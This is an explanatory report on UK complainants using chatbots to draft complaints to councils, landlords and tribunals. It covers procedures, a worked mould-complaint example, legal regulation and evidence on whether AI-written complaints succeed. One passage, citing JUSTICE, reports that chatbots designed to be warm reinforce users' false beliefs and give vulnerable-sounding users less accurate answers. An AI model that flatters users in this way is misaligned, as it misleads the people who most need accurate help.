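# AI chatbots as a "free lawyer" for complaints to UK public bodies

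## What was reported in November 2026, and which kinds of complaint does it concern?

People in the United Kingdom who are unhappy with a council, hospital, school or government department can complain in writing, usually for free. If they are not satisfied with the answer, they can often ask an independent body to review the complaint. A growing number now use a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, to write the text. An AI-assisted submission is a complaint, request, objection or appeal that a chatbot drafted wholly or partly and a person then sent. It can be a short email about missed bin collections in which the chatbot corrected the grammar, or many pages of argument that cite statutes throughout. In the second half of 2026, councils, headteachers and lawyers said publicly that such submissions were adding to their work.

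Benedict Collins wrote in TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* on 9 November 2026 that complaints to UK public bodies had "exploded in both number and length", and that many public servants blamed the popularity of chatbots. The Guardian had reported the matter the day before. The "free lawyer" in the headline is the chatbot, which gives anyone with a phone drafting help that people once paid for. Staff have more to read and answer but no extra budget, and Collins wrote that the resulting backlog, which the article calls "AI clog", is stretching budgets to breaking point and causing trouble for courts as well as councils.

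The length of complaints deserves as much attention as their number. If a council receives as many complaints as last year but each is three times as long, it has more work, and a simple count of complaints will not show this. Collins reports what public servants believe about the cause. Their view is some evidence, because they read the letters every day, but it does not establish how many of the letters came from a chatbot or how many of the senders would have complained anyway.

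Similar reports had appeared before November. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in the courtroom* cites a BBC report of 25 August 2026 about the burden of AI-generated complaints on schools and local authorities. On 30 October Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, described the annual complaints report of Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in south Wales, which covers adult and children's social services. The council had noticed more complaints in which AI had probably played a part, and a similar increase in its other work. It is hard to be certain, because a letter doesn't carry a label showing what drafted it. On 16 November Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council, also in south Wales, that was "only growing".

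Headteachers give a similar account in Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*. But in the same article Claire Archibald, a legal director at Browne Jacobson, calls the complaints a symptom of failing relations between schools and parents. If Archibald is right, chatbots have made existing quarrels easier to put in writing.

These reports use "complaint" loosely to cover letters about care homes, benefit appeals, objections to neighbours' extensions and requests for council emails. Public employees handle all of these, but quite different legal rules apply to them.

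### The body's own procedure

A complainant normally has to start with the organisation at fault. For councils in England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* sets out two stages. The council should acknowledge a complaint within five working days and answer it in full within ten more. A complainant who is still unhappy can ask for stage 2 without explaining why. A different person then considers the case, and the council should give its final response within 20 working days of acknowledging the request. The two stages together should take no more than 40 working days, or eight weeks. If the complaint is complex, the council can extend the first stage by up to ten working days and the second by up to 20, and can go beyond that only with good reason.

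The Code is guidance, so a council can depart from it, although the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman would expect a good reason. It does not apply where Parliament has laid down a separate procedure, as it has for some complaints about children's services, adult social care and public health. In adult social care the law allows only one stage, and the Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Guides Launched* records that some councils did not know this. Complaints about children's services can pass through several statutory stages.

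Most public services in Scotland also have a two-stage complaints process, but with a shorter first stage. According to the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman's *How to complain about a public service*, the organisation tries to resolve the matter within five working days, and an investigation should then take no more than 20 working days unless there is clearly a good reason. Central government departments have their own procedures. One department's *Complaints procedure* refers dissatisfied complainants to a complaints officer who is independent of the rest of the department and aims to reply within 20 working days.

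Complaining at this level is free and doesn't require an adviser. The Code's rules on the two stages set no word limit, and under them the council should address every point the complainant raises, so a longer letter can mean a longer reply. Some councils have begun to resist longer complaints a little. *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, from the London borough of Barnet, accepts AI-assisted complaints but warns that the council may ask for a shorter, clearer version before it starts work.

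### The ombudsman

An ombudsman is an independent, impartial body that investigates complaints the organisation itself has not settled. It can recommend redress, such as an apology, a changed procedure, a repair or a payment. The Ombudsman Association's *A Guide to Ombudsman Offices in the UK* (2025) describes the service as always free to the public. Parliament funds some schemes, and a levy on businesses funds others.

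The right ombudsman depends on where a person lives and which body they are complaining about. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman deals with councils and adult social care providers, the Housing Ombudsman with social landlords, and the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman with the NHS. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have a single public services ombudsman that covers councils, health and social housing. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles complaints about UK government departments wherever the complainant lives, so the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman advises people in Scotland to take passport complaints there. The Northern Ireland ombudsman can also investigate schools, while the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman cannot look at a school's internal running.

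The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *How to Complain* gives the conditions for complaints in England. The complainant should have finished the council's procedure or waited a reasonable time for an answer, usually up to 16 weeks. They should also complain within 12 months of first knowing about the problem, and good drafting does not make up for missing this limit. A friend or relative can complain for them with their permission. The ombudsman will not normally take a case if the person was not significantly affected, or if a court or tribunal would suit the problem better. It closes most of the cases it receives on grounds like these.

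Parliament recently widened this route. Since May 2026, anyone has been able to complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman about how a council manages social housing, according to its *News from the Ombudsman* (2026). Council tenants still complain about their landlord to the Housing Ombudsman. The May change will lead to some new complaints regardless of chatbot use.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that complainants do not usually need a solicitor or surveyor, and that it will ask a council to pay for one only in exceptional circumstances. In the same guidance, it asks people with a lot of papers to send only the most important at first, and says it cannot overturn a council's decision or force a council to accept a recommendation. Councils complied in 99.9% of cases,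 according to the ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* (2026), though they acted late in more than 750 instances.

At this stage, "free lawyer" is a slightly odd description, because the service was already free and its designers meant people to use it without a lawyer. The chatbot helps with the writing, which many complainants would otherwise have done alone or not at all.

By law, an MP must refer complaints about UK government departments to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, while complaints about the NHS in England can go direct. The ombudsman's *Helping your constituents use our service* explains this rule, known as the "MP filter", to MPs' offices. Its *Making a complaint about a UK government service* tells people to complain to the department first and then to approach their MP within 12 months of learning of the problem. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office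 minister Nick Thomas-Symonds told Parliament that the government had no plans to change the law (Parallel Parliament, *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman*, 2026). He defended the filter as a way for backbench MPs to hold ministers to account. The filter also means that MPs' offices do part of the reading before complaints reach the ombudsman.

### Tribunals and courts

Someone who wants a decision changed, and not just examined for fault, often needs a tribunal, a specialist judicial body that is generally less formal than a court. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Introduction to Tribunals* describes a main system with two tiers, each divided into chambers by subject. The First-tier Tribunal hears citizens' appeals against official decisions, and the Upper Tribunal mostly hears appeals from the First-tier. Other tribunals are separate from this system, including school exclusion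 panels, which local authorities run. The Judiciary's *Tribunal justice and hearings* also places employment tribunals outside the two-tier structure. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own tribunals for many subjects.

Benefit appeals are a familiar example. According to the charity Turn2us' *First Tier Tribunal appeals process*, the tribunal is completely separate from the office that made the decision, and its procedures are simpler than a court's. Claimants can appeal without paying a fee, although some other kinds of appeal carry one. The office must respond to the appeal, and the tribunal must decide it. There is no general word limit on what an appellant writes, but a judge can control what the parties file.

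Courts charge a fee to start a claim. *Make a court claim for money*, the government's guide for England and Wales, covers county court claims for money owed by a person or business; Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate processes. Under *Civil court fees (EX50)*, the fee is £35 for a claim of up to £300, £455 for one between £5,000 and £10,000, and 5% of the claim above that, up to £200,000. People on low incomes can get help with fees, including those who receive universal credit and earn less than £6,000 a year, according to Shelter's *Court and tribunal fees*. A person who wants a judge to rule on whether a public body acted lawfully usually needs judicial review, a separate High Court procedure with its own fees and a risk of paying the other side's costs.

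These charges discourage some claims, but they do little to keep claimants' documents short. The fee for a money claim depends on the sum in dispute, so a litigant in person (someone who runs a case without a lawyer) pays the same for three pages of argument as for 60. Browne Jacobson's lawyers already see long, elaborate AI-generated documents from such claimants.

### Information requests, objections, parking appeals and letters to MPs

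Public bodies also receive submissions that are not strictly complaints. A freedom of information (FOI) request is a request for recorded information that a public body holds. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to make one, and they need not give a reason. Scotland has its own Act and its own regulator, the Scottish Information Commissioner. Planning objections, challenges to parking penalties and letters to MPs involve even less formality.

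| Route | Who may use it | Cost | Limit on length | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOI request | Anyone | Usually free | None | The public body, normally within 20 working days |
| Planning objection | Anyone, not only neighbours | Free | None in law, though some web forms cap the text | The council must weigh relevant points but owes no personal reply |
| Appeal against a council parking penalty (England and Wales) | The person liable for the penalty | Free | No fixed limit | The council first, then an independent adjudicator |
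| Letter to an MP | By custom, the MP's own constituents | Free | None | No law obliges the MP to reply |

Chatbots suit all of these because the sender has to produce little more than formal prose. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the civic technology charity mySociety, lists planning objections, letters to representatives, FOI requests and consultation responses as processes that take time or expertise, and a chatbot can reduce the need for both. The charity also notes that a chatbot can suggest the complaint itself, by offering to draft one when a user has only described a problem.

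The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* says that AI can help people write clear and focused requests. It can also produce requests that are needlessly complicated or contain invented facts, which creates extra work for the public body.

### Why most routes are free and open-ended

Apart from the courts and some tribunals, almost every route lets people complain in their own words at no charge. A fee would keep out many of those with the most to complain about, because the people who depend most on public services tend to have the least money. Tick-boxes would not help much, because a body that has made a mistake needs to know what happened, when, and what harm it did, and it cannot predict the answers.

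The system could be this open partly because writing was hard. Economists and designers use the word "friction" for the money, time or effort it takes to submit something. Complaints involved plenty of it even without a fee. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that many people found a formal complaint or an FOI request daunting to compose, and that complicated procedures put off people with legitimate grievances. This difficulty kept the volume down, though no official had set it as a limit. It sorted cases poorly, because it held back a carer with a strong case and little confidence more than a practised letter-writer with a weak one.

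Chatbots remove much of this friction for people sending complaints, but not for the staff who read them. An article in Local Government Lawyer points out that public bodies have legal duties to consider, check and meaningfully answer what people send them. mySociety warns that if submissions multiply without a matching increase in staff, a system may slow down, collapse or ration access in new ways. A slower system also hurts people who never used a chatbot, because their complaints wait in the same queue.

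There is also a large unmet need for help. The legal charity JUSTICE reports its finding in the title *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice*. Some of those people would get no advice without a chatbot. Whether the "free lawyer" is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it improves people's access to redress, and how much it burdens the receiving bodies and the other complainants in the queue.

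## What does a chatbot do for a complainant, and how does that differ from having a lawyer?

Most routes for complaining to a public body are free, so a chatbot mainly saves the complainant effort. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the effort of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out what a service offers, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, the supporting documents and the replies to officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the feeling of having lost control of one's affairs. Someone complaining about a hospital may face all three, because they have to find out who handles complaints, write down what happened and when, and go over it again each time somebody new takes on the file.

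Moynihan and colleagues collected evidence, mostly from American benefits, that such burdens can determine whether people apply at all. The officials who design a procedure may see them as trivial. When the US tax authority sent reminders to people who seemed entitled to a tax credit for low earners but had not claimed it, take-up among them rose by 41%. In another experiment, simple reminders worked better than complicated ones. Claiming money is different from complaining, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Moynihan and colleagues also accept that many burdens serve a legitimate purpose.

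Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, matched each of these costs with the AI abilities that could lower it. Here is their list, shortened and fitted to a complaint:

| Cost | The complainant's difficulty | What AI can do about it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Complicated rules and procedures | Summarise them in plain language | An ordinary chatbot |
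| Learning | Not knowing whether a rule applies | Compare the person's facts with the rule | The rule itself, often from a web search |
| Compliance | Legal writing and forms | Draft text that fits the case | The person's account |
| Compliance | Finding and attaching documents | Retrieve and format them | Access to the person's files |
| Compliance | Deadlines and follow-up letters | Track dates, send reminders or replies | Scheduled tasks and a calendar |
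| Psychological | Explaining the case again to each official | Keep the whole history | Memory across conversations |
| Psychological | Wearing, repeated contact with officials | Chase progress and deal with rejections | Email or telephone tools |

Complainants so far seem to use chatbots mostly for explanation and drafting. In 87% of the surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues examined, AI's role was to produce sophisticated legal text cheaply. Other uses may be undercounted, because staff can recognise a chatbot's prose but cannot tell when a chatbot has reminded a complainant of a deadline.

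### A worked example: mould in a child's bedroom

This example is invented, but the rules in it are real. Maria rents a flat in England from a housing association. On Monday 5 October 2026 she reports black mould in her son's bedroom through the landlord's website and attaches two photographs. On Friday 16 October the landlord refuses by letter to do any repairs. A housing officer has looked at the photographs, found "no significant hazard" and blamed condensation. The officer advises Maria to open the windows more. Maria uploads a photo of the letter to a chatbot and asks what she can do.

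The chatbot starts by explaining the letter. "Significant hazard" is a term from Awaab's Law, a set of rules for social housing in England. The law is named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 from a lung condition caused by mould. Under the government's guidance for tenants, *Awaab's Law* (2025), mould is a significant hazard if a responsible landlord would see it as urgent, given what the landlord knows and what the tenant has told it about the household. The landlord has ten working days from the report to investigate. If it finds a significant hazard, it has five more to make the home safe. Maria's landlord answered a day before the deadline, and because it found no hazard, the five-day deadline never began.

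So accusing the landlord of lateness would fail, and the chatbot has to find Maria a better procedure. A landlord may investigate from photographs alone, but a tenant who thinks that was not enough can ask for an in-person inspection, which the landlord must carry out within ten working days. If Maria asks on Monday 19 October, the landlord has until Monday 2 November. This right is in one row of a table in the seventh section of the guidance, so she would probably not have found it without help.

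Maria's account, typed on a phone, jumps between this autumn and last winter, a broken extractor fan and a rude telephone call. The chatbot puts the events in date order and asks who sleeps in the room and whether anyone has a health condition. Her son has asthma, which she did not mention in her report. The guidance lists asthma as a condition that can make mould more serious, and it does not require a doctor's evidence. The asthma is the fact most likely to change the landlord's mind, and it came out only because the chatbot asked. If the chatbot had gone straight to drafting, it could have written a fluent letter that left the asthma out. Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* warns that AI can overlook important personal circumstances, and Barnet Council tells complainants that their genuine concerns sometimes get lost in the AI-assisted version.

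A chatbot can also supply the legal citation in seconds. Few tenants would know that the rules are the Hazards in Social Housing (Prescribed Requirements) (England) Regulations 2025. The chatbot should look the rules up, because they are changing. The government's page *Awaab’s Law in the social rented sector* gives 30 November 2026 as the start of a second phase, which, according to West Berkshire Council, covers further dangers such as cold, fire and falls. A model trained before then may describe the old version if it does not search.

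An angry letter can run to several pages without asking for anything. The chatbot turns Maria's grievance into requests that the landlord can grant or refuse: an inspection in person by 2 November, a written summary within three working days of the inspection, and free temporary accommodation if the inspector confirms a hazard that the landlord cannot make safe in time. The central paragraph of the draft might read: "Your decision of 16 October relied on two photographs. It did not take account of my son's asthma, which I had not told you about. Please inspect the room in person by 2 November." Maria still has to read the draft before sending it. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* passes on regulators' advice to people who write information requests with AI. Its first check, that the AI has not changed the scope of the request, applies equally to complaints.

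Suppose no inspector comes by 2 November. The next day Maria returns to the same conversation and asks for a formal complaint, and the chatbot reuses the chronology and adds the missed date. Good drafting doesn't shorten the process that follows. Social landlords have the same two stages and time limits as councils, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *Help if you are waiting for a final response*, so the landlord must answer by 24 November unless it explains in writing why it needs longer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, stage 2 could last into January. After that Maria can go to the Housing Ombudsman.

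Real conversations look much like parts of this one. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes 77 conversations that people in the UK had with chatbots about their own legal problems and then shared with researchers. Landlord and tenant disputes were common. Many people asked the chatbot to improve a text they had already written, for example by making a complaint more "impactful" or friendlier. Others asked it to write a whole letter. One person, whom a bailiff had contacted about council tax on a former home, asked for a script to use on the phone. Participants chose which conversations to share, so the collection is a better guide to the kinds of help people want than to how often they want each.

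### What a lawyer or adviser adds

A housing solicitor or an experienced charity adviser might well send the same letter as Maria's chatbot, but they would question her first. They would ask, for example, whether the landlord had already tried to visit. Under Awaab's Law, a landlord that has made several proper attempts to get in may not be responsible for the delay, so an appointment that Maria missed and forgot about could undo the complaint. An adviser would also ask to see the earlier emails and might phone the landlord. A chatbot can ask the same questions, and a good one often will, but it mostly has to work with what Maria chooses to type.

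People do not always want such questions. In one conversation that JUSTICE collected, a person described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. Others said they felt frightened or powerless. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers. The comfort that makes complaining less daunting may therefore also make the advice worse.

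Lawyers also tell people when to drop a complaint. A no-win, no-fee solicitor loses money on a hopeless case, and a charity with a waiting list has to use its time where it can help. Both have a reason to tell a client that the grievance is real but the claim is weak. A chatbot costs no more to run for a weak complaint than for a strong one. It can argue the landlord's side well if Maria asks it to, but many people won't think to ask.

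A lawyer's work is not always reliable. Some people in JUSTICE's study already had a lawyer and used the chatbot to check the lawyer's work. One had discovered that their conveyancing solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height.

A lawyer and a chatbot differ most clearly when their help is bad. A solicitor owes the client a duty of care, so a client who loses money through the solicitor's carelessness can sue for negligence. Solicitors' firms must carry insurance, so there is normally money to pay such a claim. A client can also complain about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman for free. Somebody who gets help directly from an AI tool may have none of these protections, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. The Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, accepts that general consumer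 and data protection law may apply in theory, but notes that those rules weren't designed for AI-generated legal advice.

Under the professional principles in section 1 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* (2007), authorised lawyers should keep their clients' affairs confidential. Those who conduct cases also have a duty to the court to act with independence in the interests of justice, which can mean disappointing the client. A chatbot company handles Maria's messages under its own privacy terms and data protection law.

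Legal professional privilege goes further than confidentiality because it lets a client refuse to show even a court what they and their lawyer wrote to each other for legal advice. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court kept this protection for the legal profession and declined to extend it to tax advice from accountants. Maria's chatbot is not a lawyer, so if her dispute ended in court, the landlord might ask to see the conversation, including any message in which she wondered whether drying clothes indoors had caused the mould. A separate privilege covers documents that people create mainly for a court case. It might protect some chats, but probably not one that began as a question about a letter.

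Maria loses little by not having these protections when she first complains to her landlord. She can correct a poor stage 1 letter at stage 2, nobody will order her to pay the landlord's costs, and the complaint may never need a lawyer. The protections matter far more when one missed date or careless admission can lose a case, as in a judicial review or when a landlord asks a court to evict. In such cases, a lawyer or adviser might also point out an option Maria had not considered. A tenant can ask a court to order repairs or compensation, and West Berkshire Council notes that legal aid may be available for this.

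### Who can get a lawyer, and who turns to a chatbot?

For many people the real alternative to a chatbot is no professional help. According to the Legal Services Board (2026), around 32% of adults in England and Wales have a legal problem and get no professional support, often because of cost, complexity or not knowing where to turn. LSE Law's *Masters Lecture 2026* (2026) also cites 32%, from the Board's 2024 survey of 17,000 adults. In cases closer to Maria's, where a landlord seeks possession of a tenant's home, the lecture reports that between 60% and 70% of tenants have no representation at the court hearing.

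Legal aid, the public money that pays for lawyers for people who cannot afford them, has become harder to find. Public Law Project's *No system at all* links the shortage to a 2012 Act and to fees that make the work unprofitable. It describes "legal aid deserts", areas with few or no providers. The New Law Journal's *Public Accounts Committee warn of ‘extinction’ risk for legal aid* (2026) reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found large gaps in parts of the country in January 2026, particularly for housing and debt advice. In 2025 the government had committed an extra £20 million for early advice on housing and immigration, the first increase since 1996.

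Money for providers does not help people who earn too much to qualify for legal aid. In July 2026 another committee of MPs, the Justice Committee, said frozen eligibility limits had created a "justice gap" (So, *House of Commons report finds UK’s criminal legal aid sector ‘financially unsustainable’*, 2026). It called the government's reply "highly disappointing" (Legal Futures, *MPs “deeply concerned” by government’s approach to legal aid*, 2026). Free advice is also under strain. The committee's chair, Catherine Atkinson, said that demand for legal help was rising while advice services were shrinking (Justice Committee, *Committee calls on MoJ to establish an ‘NHS 111’ style national legal service*, 2026).

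The best UK figures on chatbot use come from a study by JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Between December 2025 and January 2026 the researchers surveyed 3,287 people, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those 1,428, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 with a recent legal problem and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The survey ran almost a year ago, so current use is probably higher. On the other hand, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, which is very unlikely to reach people who avoid the internet. The disputes included faulty goods and problems with employers, so 16.3% is not the share of complaints to public bodies that involve AI.

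Only 6% of the 233 chatbot users had used nothing else, which suggests that chatbots were not mainly helping people who had nobody else to ask. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, including friends, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for other people with a dispute. They were somewhat more likely than the others to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

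The survey cannot show whether chatbots are replacing solicitors for some of these people, because those with smaller disputes or less money might be both more likely to try a chatbot and less likely to pay a lawyer. Canadian Lawyer's *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27* reports that little research follows people over time as they move between AI, advisers and lawyers. The survey did find that chatbot users were younger than other people with disputes, and more likely to be male and in work. JUSTICE concludes that the gap in access to justice may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed, which would mean that chatbots are so far mostly helping people who could already get help elsewhere.

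### Why the law lets a chatbot give legal advice

In England and Wales, people can give most kinds of legal advice without being lawyers. Immigration advice is an exception: under the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999, it is an offence to give it in the course of a business without being registered or otherwise qualified. The Legal Services Act 2007 restricts only six "reserved legal activities", listed in the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*: appearing before a court, conducting litigation, preparing certain formal documents about property and court proceedings, probate work, the work of notaries, and administering oaths. It is an offence to carry on any of these without authorisation or an exemption. The list does not include advising someone on how the law applies to their dispute or helping them to resolve it. Nothing Maria's chatbot did therefore needed authorisation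 under the 2007 Act, nor would a neighbour have needed it to give her the same help.

A chatbot's help comes closer to reserved legal work if Maria goes to court. Starting and running a case is reserved, but people may do it for themselves, so Maria can ask a chatbot for guidance and then file and argue her own claim. A company that offered to issue and run the claim for her would need authorisation or an exemption. It is a separate offence to wilfully pretend to be a barrister.

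Most specialist legal chatbots are also unregulated. According to the Legal Services Board's *Chair's blog*, the Board does not oversee Contend, an AI service that answers legal questions. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that the government still included Contend when it gave a parliamentary committee four examples of companies that use AI to widen access to justice. Three of the four are unregulated. The other, Law Fairy, is authorised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It combines AI with a fixed set of legal rules and started with immigration law.

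General chatbots have no such specialism, and their makers limit how people may use them. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its products for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. That wording suits countries where only lawyers may give legal advice. In England and Wales, the 2007 Act requires no licence for advice on a housing complaint, so it is unclear whether the ban applies to someone like Maria.

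Researchers for the Legal Services Board searched 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions for standards that apply to AI tools offering legal help directly to the public. They found almost none written specifically for such tools. Of the standards they did identify, 58% were unenforceable guidance. Protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable users, referring people to specialist help, and giving them a way to complain.

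The public expects more than this. In a survey of 1,000 adults that the Legal Services Board published alongside the review, 70% expected AI to make legal services easier to access, but 57% preferred compulsory regulation to voluntary standards alone. People also wanted a minimum guarantee of accuracy, some human oversight and redress for harm. An opinion article in the Law Gazette argues that the structure of the 2007 Act denies people that redress and leaves companies without specialist guidance that could help them build better tools.

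The law may change. In November 2026 the Ministry of Justice promised a comprehensive review of how the state regulates legal services. *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform* (Rose, 2026) reports that later that month the Justice Committee named unregulated providers' use of technology as one of three core problems with the system. The committee also wants the government to invest in an AI-assisted legal support platform, with independent evaluation and a route to human help. But it warned that poorly targeted regulation could raise the cost of cheap and not-for-profit services.

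According to the explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*, the Lord Chancellor can already add any legal activity to the reserved list by order. Adding legal advice would bring chatbots under regulation, but without an exemption it would also cover volunteers at advice charities who help tenants write to their landlords.

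## Do AI-assisted complaints succeed, and where do they go wrong?

Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, tenants in their seventies, could not get legal aid or afford a lawyer when their landlord, Wargrave on Thames Housing Association, sought possession of their home. They lost at trial, but then appealed to the High Court without a lawyer, using AI legal software, and won, according to Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* (2 December 2026).

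The dispute was about what the electricity charge in the tenancy agreement covered. Foster and Hitchens paid rent, a service charge, and separate charges for electricity and water. They had stopped using their underfloor heating, which they believed was unsafe, and had stopped paying the electricity charge. The association argued that the charge also covered electricity in the communal areas, so the tenants were in breach. The trial judge found against them and made a suspended possession order, which lets tenants stay only while they keep to its conditions. On appeal, Mr Justice Sweeting decided that the electricity charge did not cover electricity for the communal areas or for services already paid for through the service charge. The association therefore could not recover all of the disputed money under the clause it had relied on, and both sides accepted that the possession order could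 not stand.

Most of the detail about the software comes from a later judgment on who should pay for it, dated 19 November 2026 (2026 EWHC 3000 (KB)). According to *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026), the couple borrowed from Hitchens's brother and paid £124 a month for 12 months, £1,488 in total. They chose the provider's specialist legal agent and used it to find earlier cases, research the law and prepare their submissions. The association objected that the subscription was an overhead, which a losing party does not have to pay. Sweeting disagreed, holding that it was an expense of doing their own legal work. He applied the usual two-part test of whether the expense properly counts as a disbursement (money paid out for the case, which a court can make the loser repay) and, if so, whether it was reasonable and proportionate. He allowed the full £1,488 but substantially cut their separate claim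 for their own time.

*Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judge, Sweeting, thought the tool made "a real contribution" to presenting the case. He noted that the couple had not used a free or general chatbot, and warned that other litigants would not recover such costs automatically. He called their submissions careful and reasonably focused. Foster and Hitchens must get some of the credit for that, because they had to decide what to use and argue it in court. Nobody can say whether they would have lost without the software, or whether a free chatbot would have done as well.

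The case suited the tool because it was an appeal about the meaning of a clause, which depends on a document and earlier decisions that software can search. Most complaints to a council are about what happened, and the complainant has to supply those facts.

### Other people who won

Lyle Hopkins, an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training, had a dispute that depended much more on facts. The energy company SSE was demanding £1,091 from him over a defunct electricity meter. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes how Hopkins used AI to assemble more than 100 pages of papers, write the legal argument, plan his cross-examination and answer SSE's late evidence within a day. He argued the case himself against a barrister. The judge declared that Hopkins did not owe the money and awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience, noting that wherever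 SSE had made him prove a point, he had produced the document.

Hopkins also wanted £250 for damage to his credit score, but this part of his claim failed because the judge did not think the law recognised such a claim and Hopkins had not proved any loss. He had started with an old version of ChatGPT that was bad at checking the law, and he believes a newer model would have steered him away from the credit-score claim.

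A south London tenant identified only as David used AI for the simpler task of challenging a rent increase of £17.92 a month. He found the central evidence himself by looking up the rents of similar flats on the property site Zoopla. An AI model drafted his challenge and helped him compile the evidence. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month.

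People can also buy a supervised version of this help. Garfield, an AI-based law firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved in 2025, won a case, recovering £7,000 for about £400 in fees, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Unlike Hopkins and David, its clients have the protections of a regulated firm.

These stories show that people can win with AI's help. They can't be used to estimate how often people win, because someone who loses a small claim is much less likely to contact a journalist. None of the opponents was a council or a government department.

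### Do AI-written complaints win more often?

The best evidence comes from the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, keeps a public database of complaints about financial companies and the companies' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints, sent between March 2015 and March 2024. They used a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote each one. The program flagged almost none from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that it seldom misidentified human writing as AI writing. By March 2024 it was flagging 9.8%.

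The researchers compared outcomes only for the clear cases after the release, meaning complaints that scored either at least 99% or at most 5% for AI. Companies gave monetary or other relief to 49.3% of the likely AI complaints and 39.9% of the likely human ones.

The gap alone does not show that AI caused the extra relief. Chatbot users might, for example, complain about problems that companies fix more readily. When Shin and colleagues controlled for time and for about 200 types of problem, the gap roughly halved. (In log-odds, the scale their model uses for the chance of success, it fell from about 0.38 to 0.20.)

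Chatbot users may also differ from other people in ways that a database does not record. To account for this, the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use a chatbot but have no other effect on the company's decision. They used the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home in the complainant's zip code. Both predicted AI use. Neither had a detectable link with relief before chatbots existed, as expected if they affect relief only through AI use. With this method, the researchers estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

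This correction widened the gap again, to about 0.34 in log-odds. The increase implies that people who turned to AI were otherwise less likely to get relief, so chatbots were helping some who would have done badly alone. That is slightly at odds with JUSTICE's British survey, in which chatbot users already drew on more sources of help than other people with disputes, though people can consult many sources and still write a poor letter.

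Shin and colleagues then tested why AI might help, in three online experiments with 1,010 Americans who played the role of complaint handlers. The complaints all contained the same facts, but a language model had made some of them clearer and more professional. Participants were more likely to grant relief when they read the edited versions. So at least part of the benefit came from presentation, without any new fact or legal point. This helps complainants but reflects slightly badly on complaint departments, because a fair investigator should reach the same result on the same facts, however well the complaint is written.

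A first-stage complaint to a British council is like the American complaints in that it is free and written, and the organisation judges its own conduct. Clear writing could well help there. It probably helps less at an ombudsman's office, where investigators can ask for the council's records instead of relying on the letter. An ombudsman's uphold rate cannot show whether AI assistance helps, because it combines AI-assisted complaints with all the others.

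The age of the data also matters. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2023) was the first version of the study, and even the final version's data stop at March 2024. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, which should help complainants. But fewer than one complaint in ten was flagged as AI-written then, so a polished letter stood out. If most letters are now polished, a complainant no longer gains that advantage, and staff who recognise a chatbot's style may trust the letter less.

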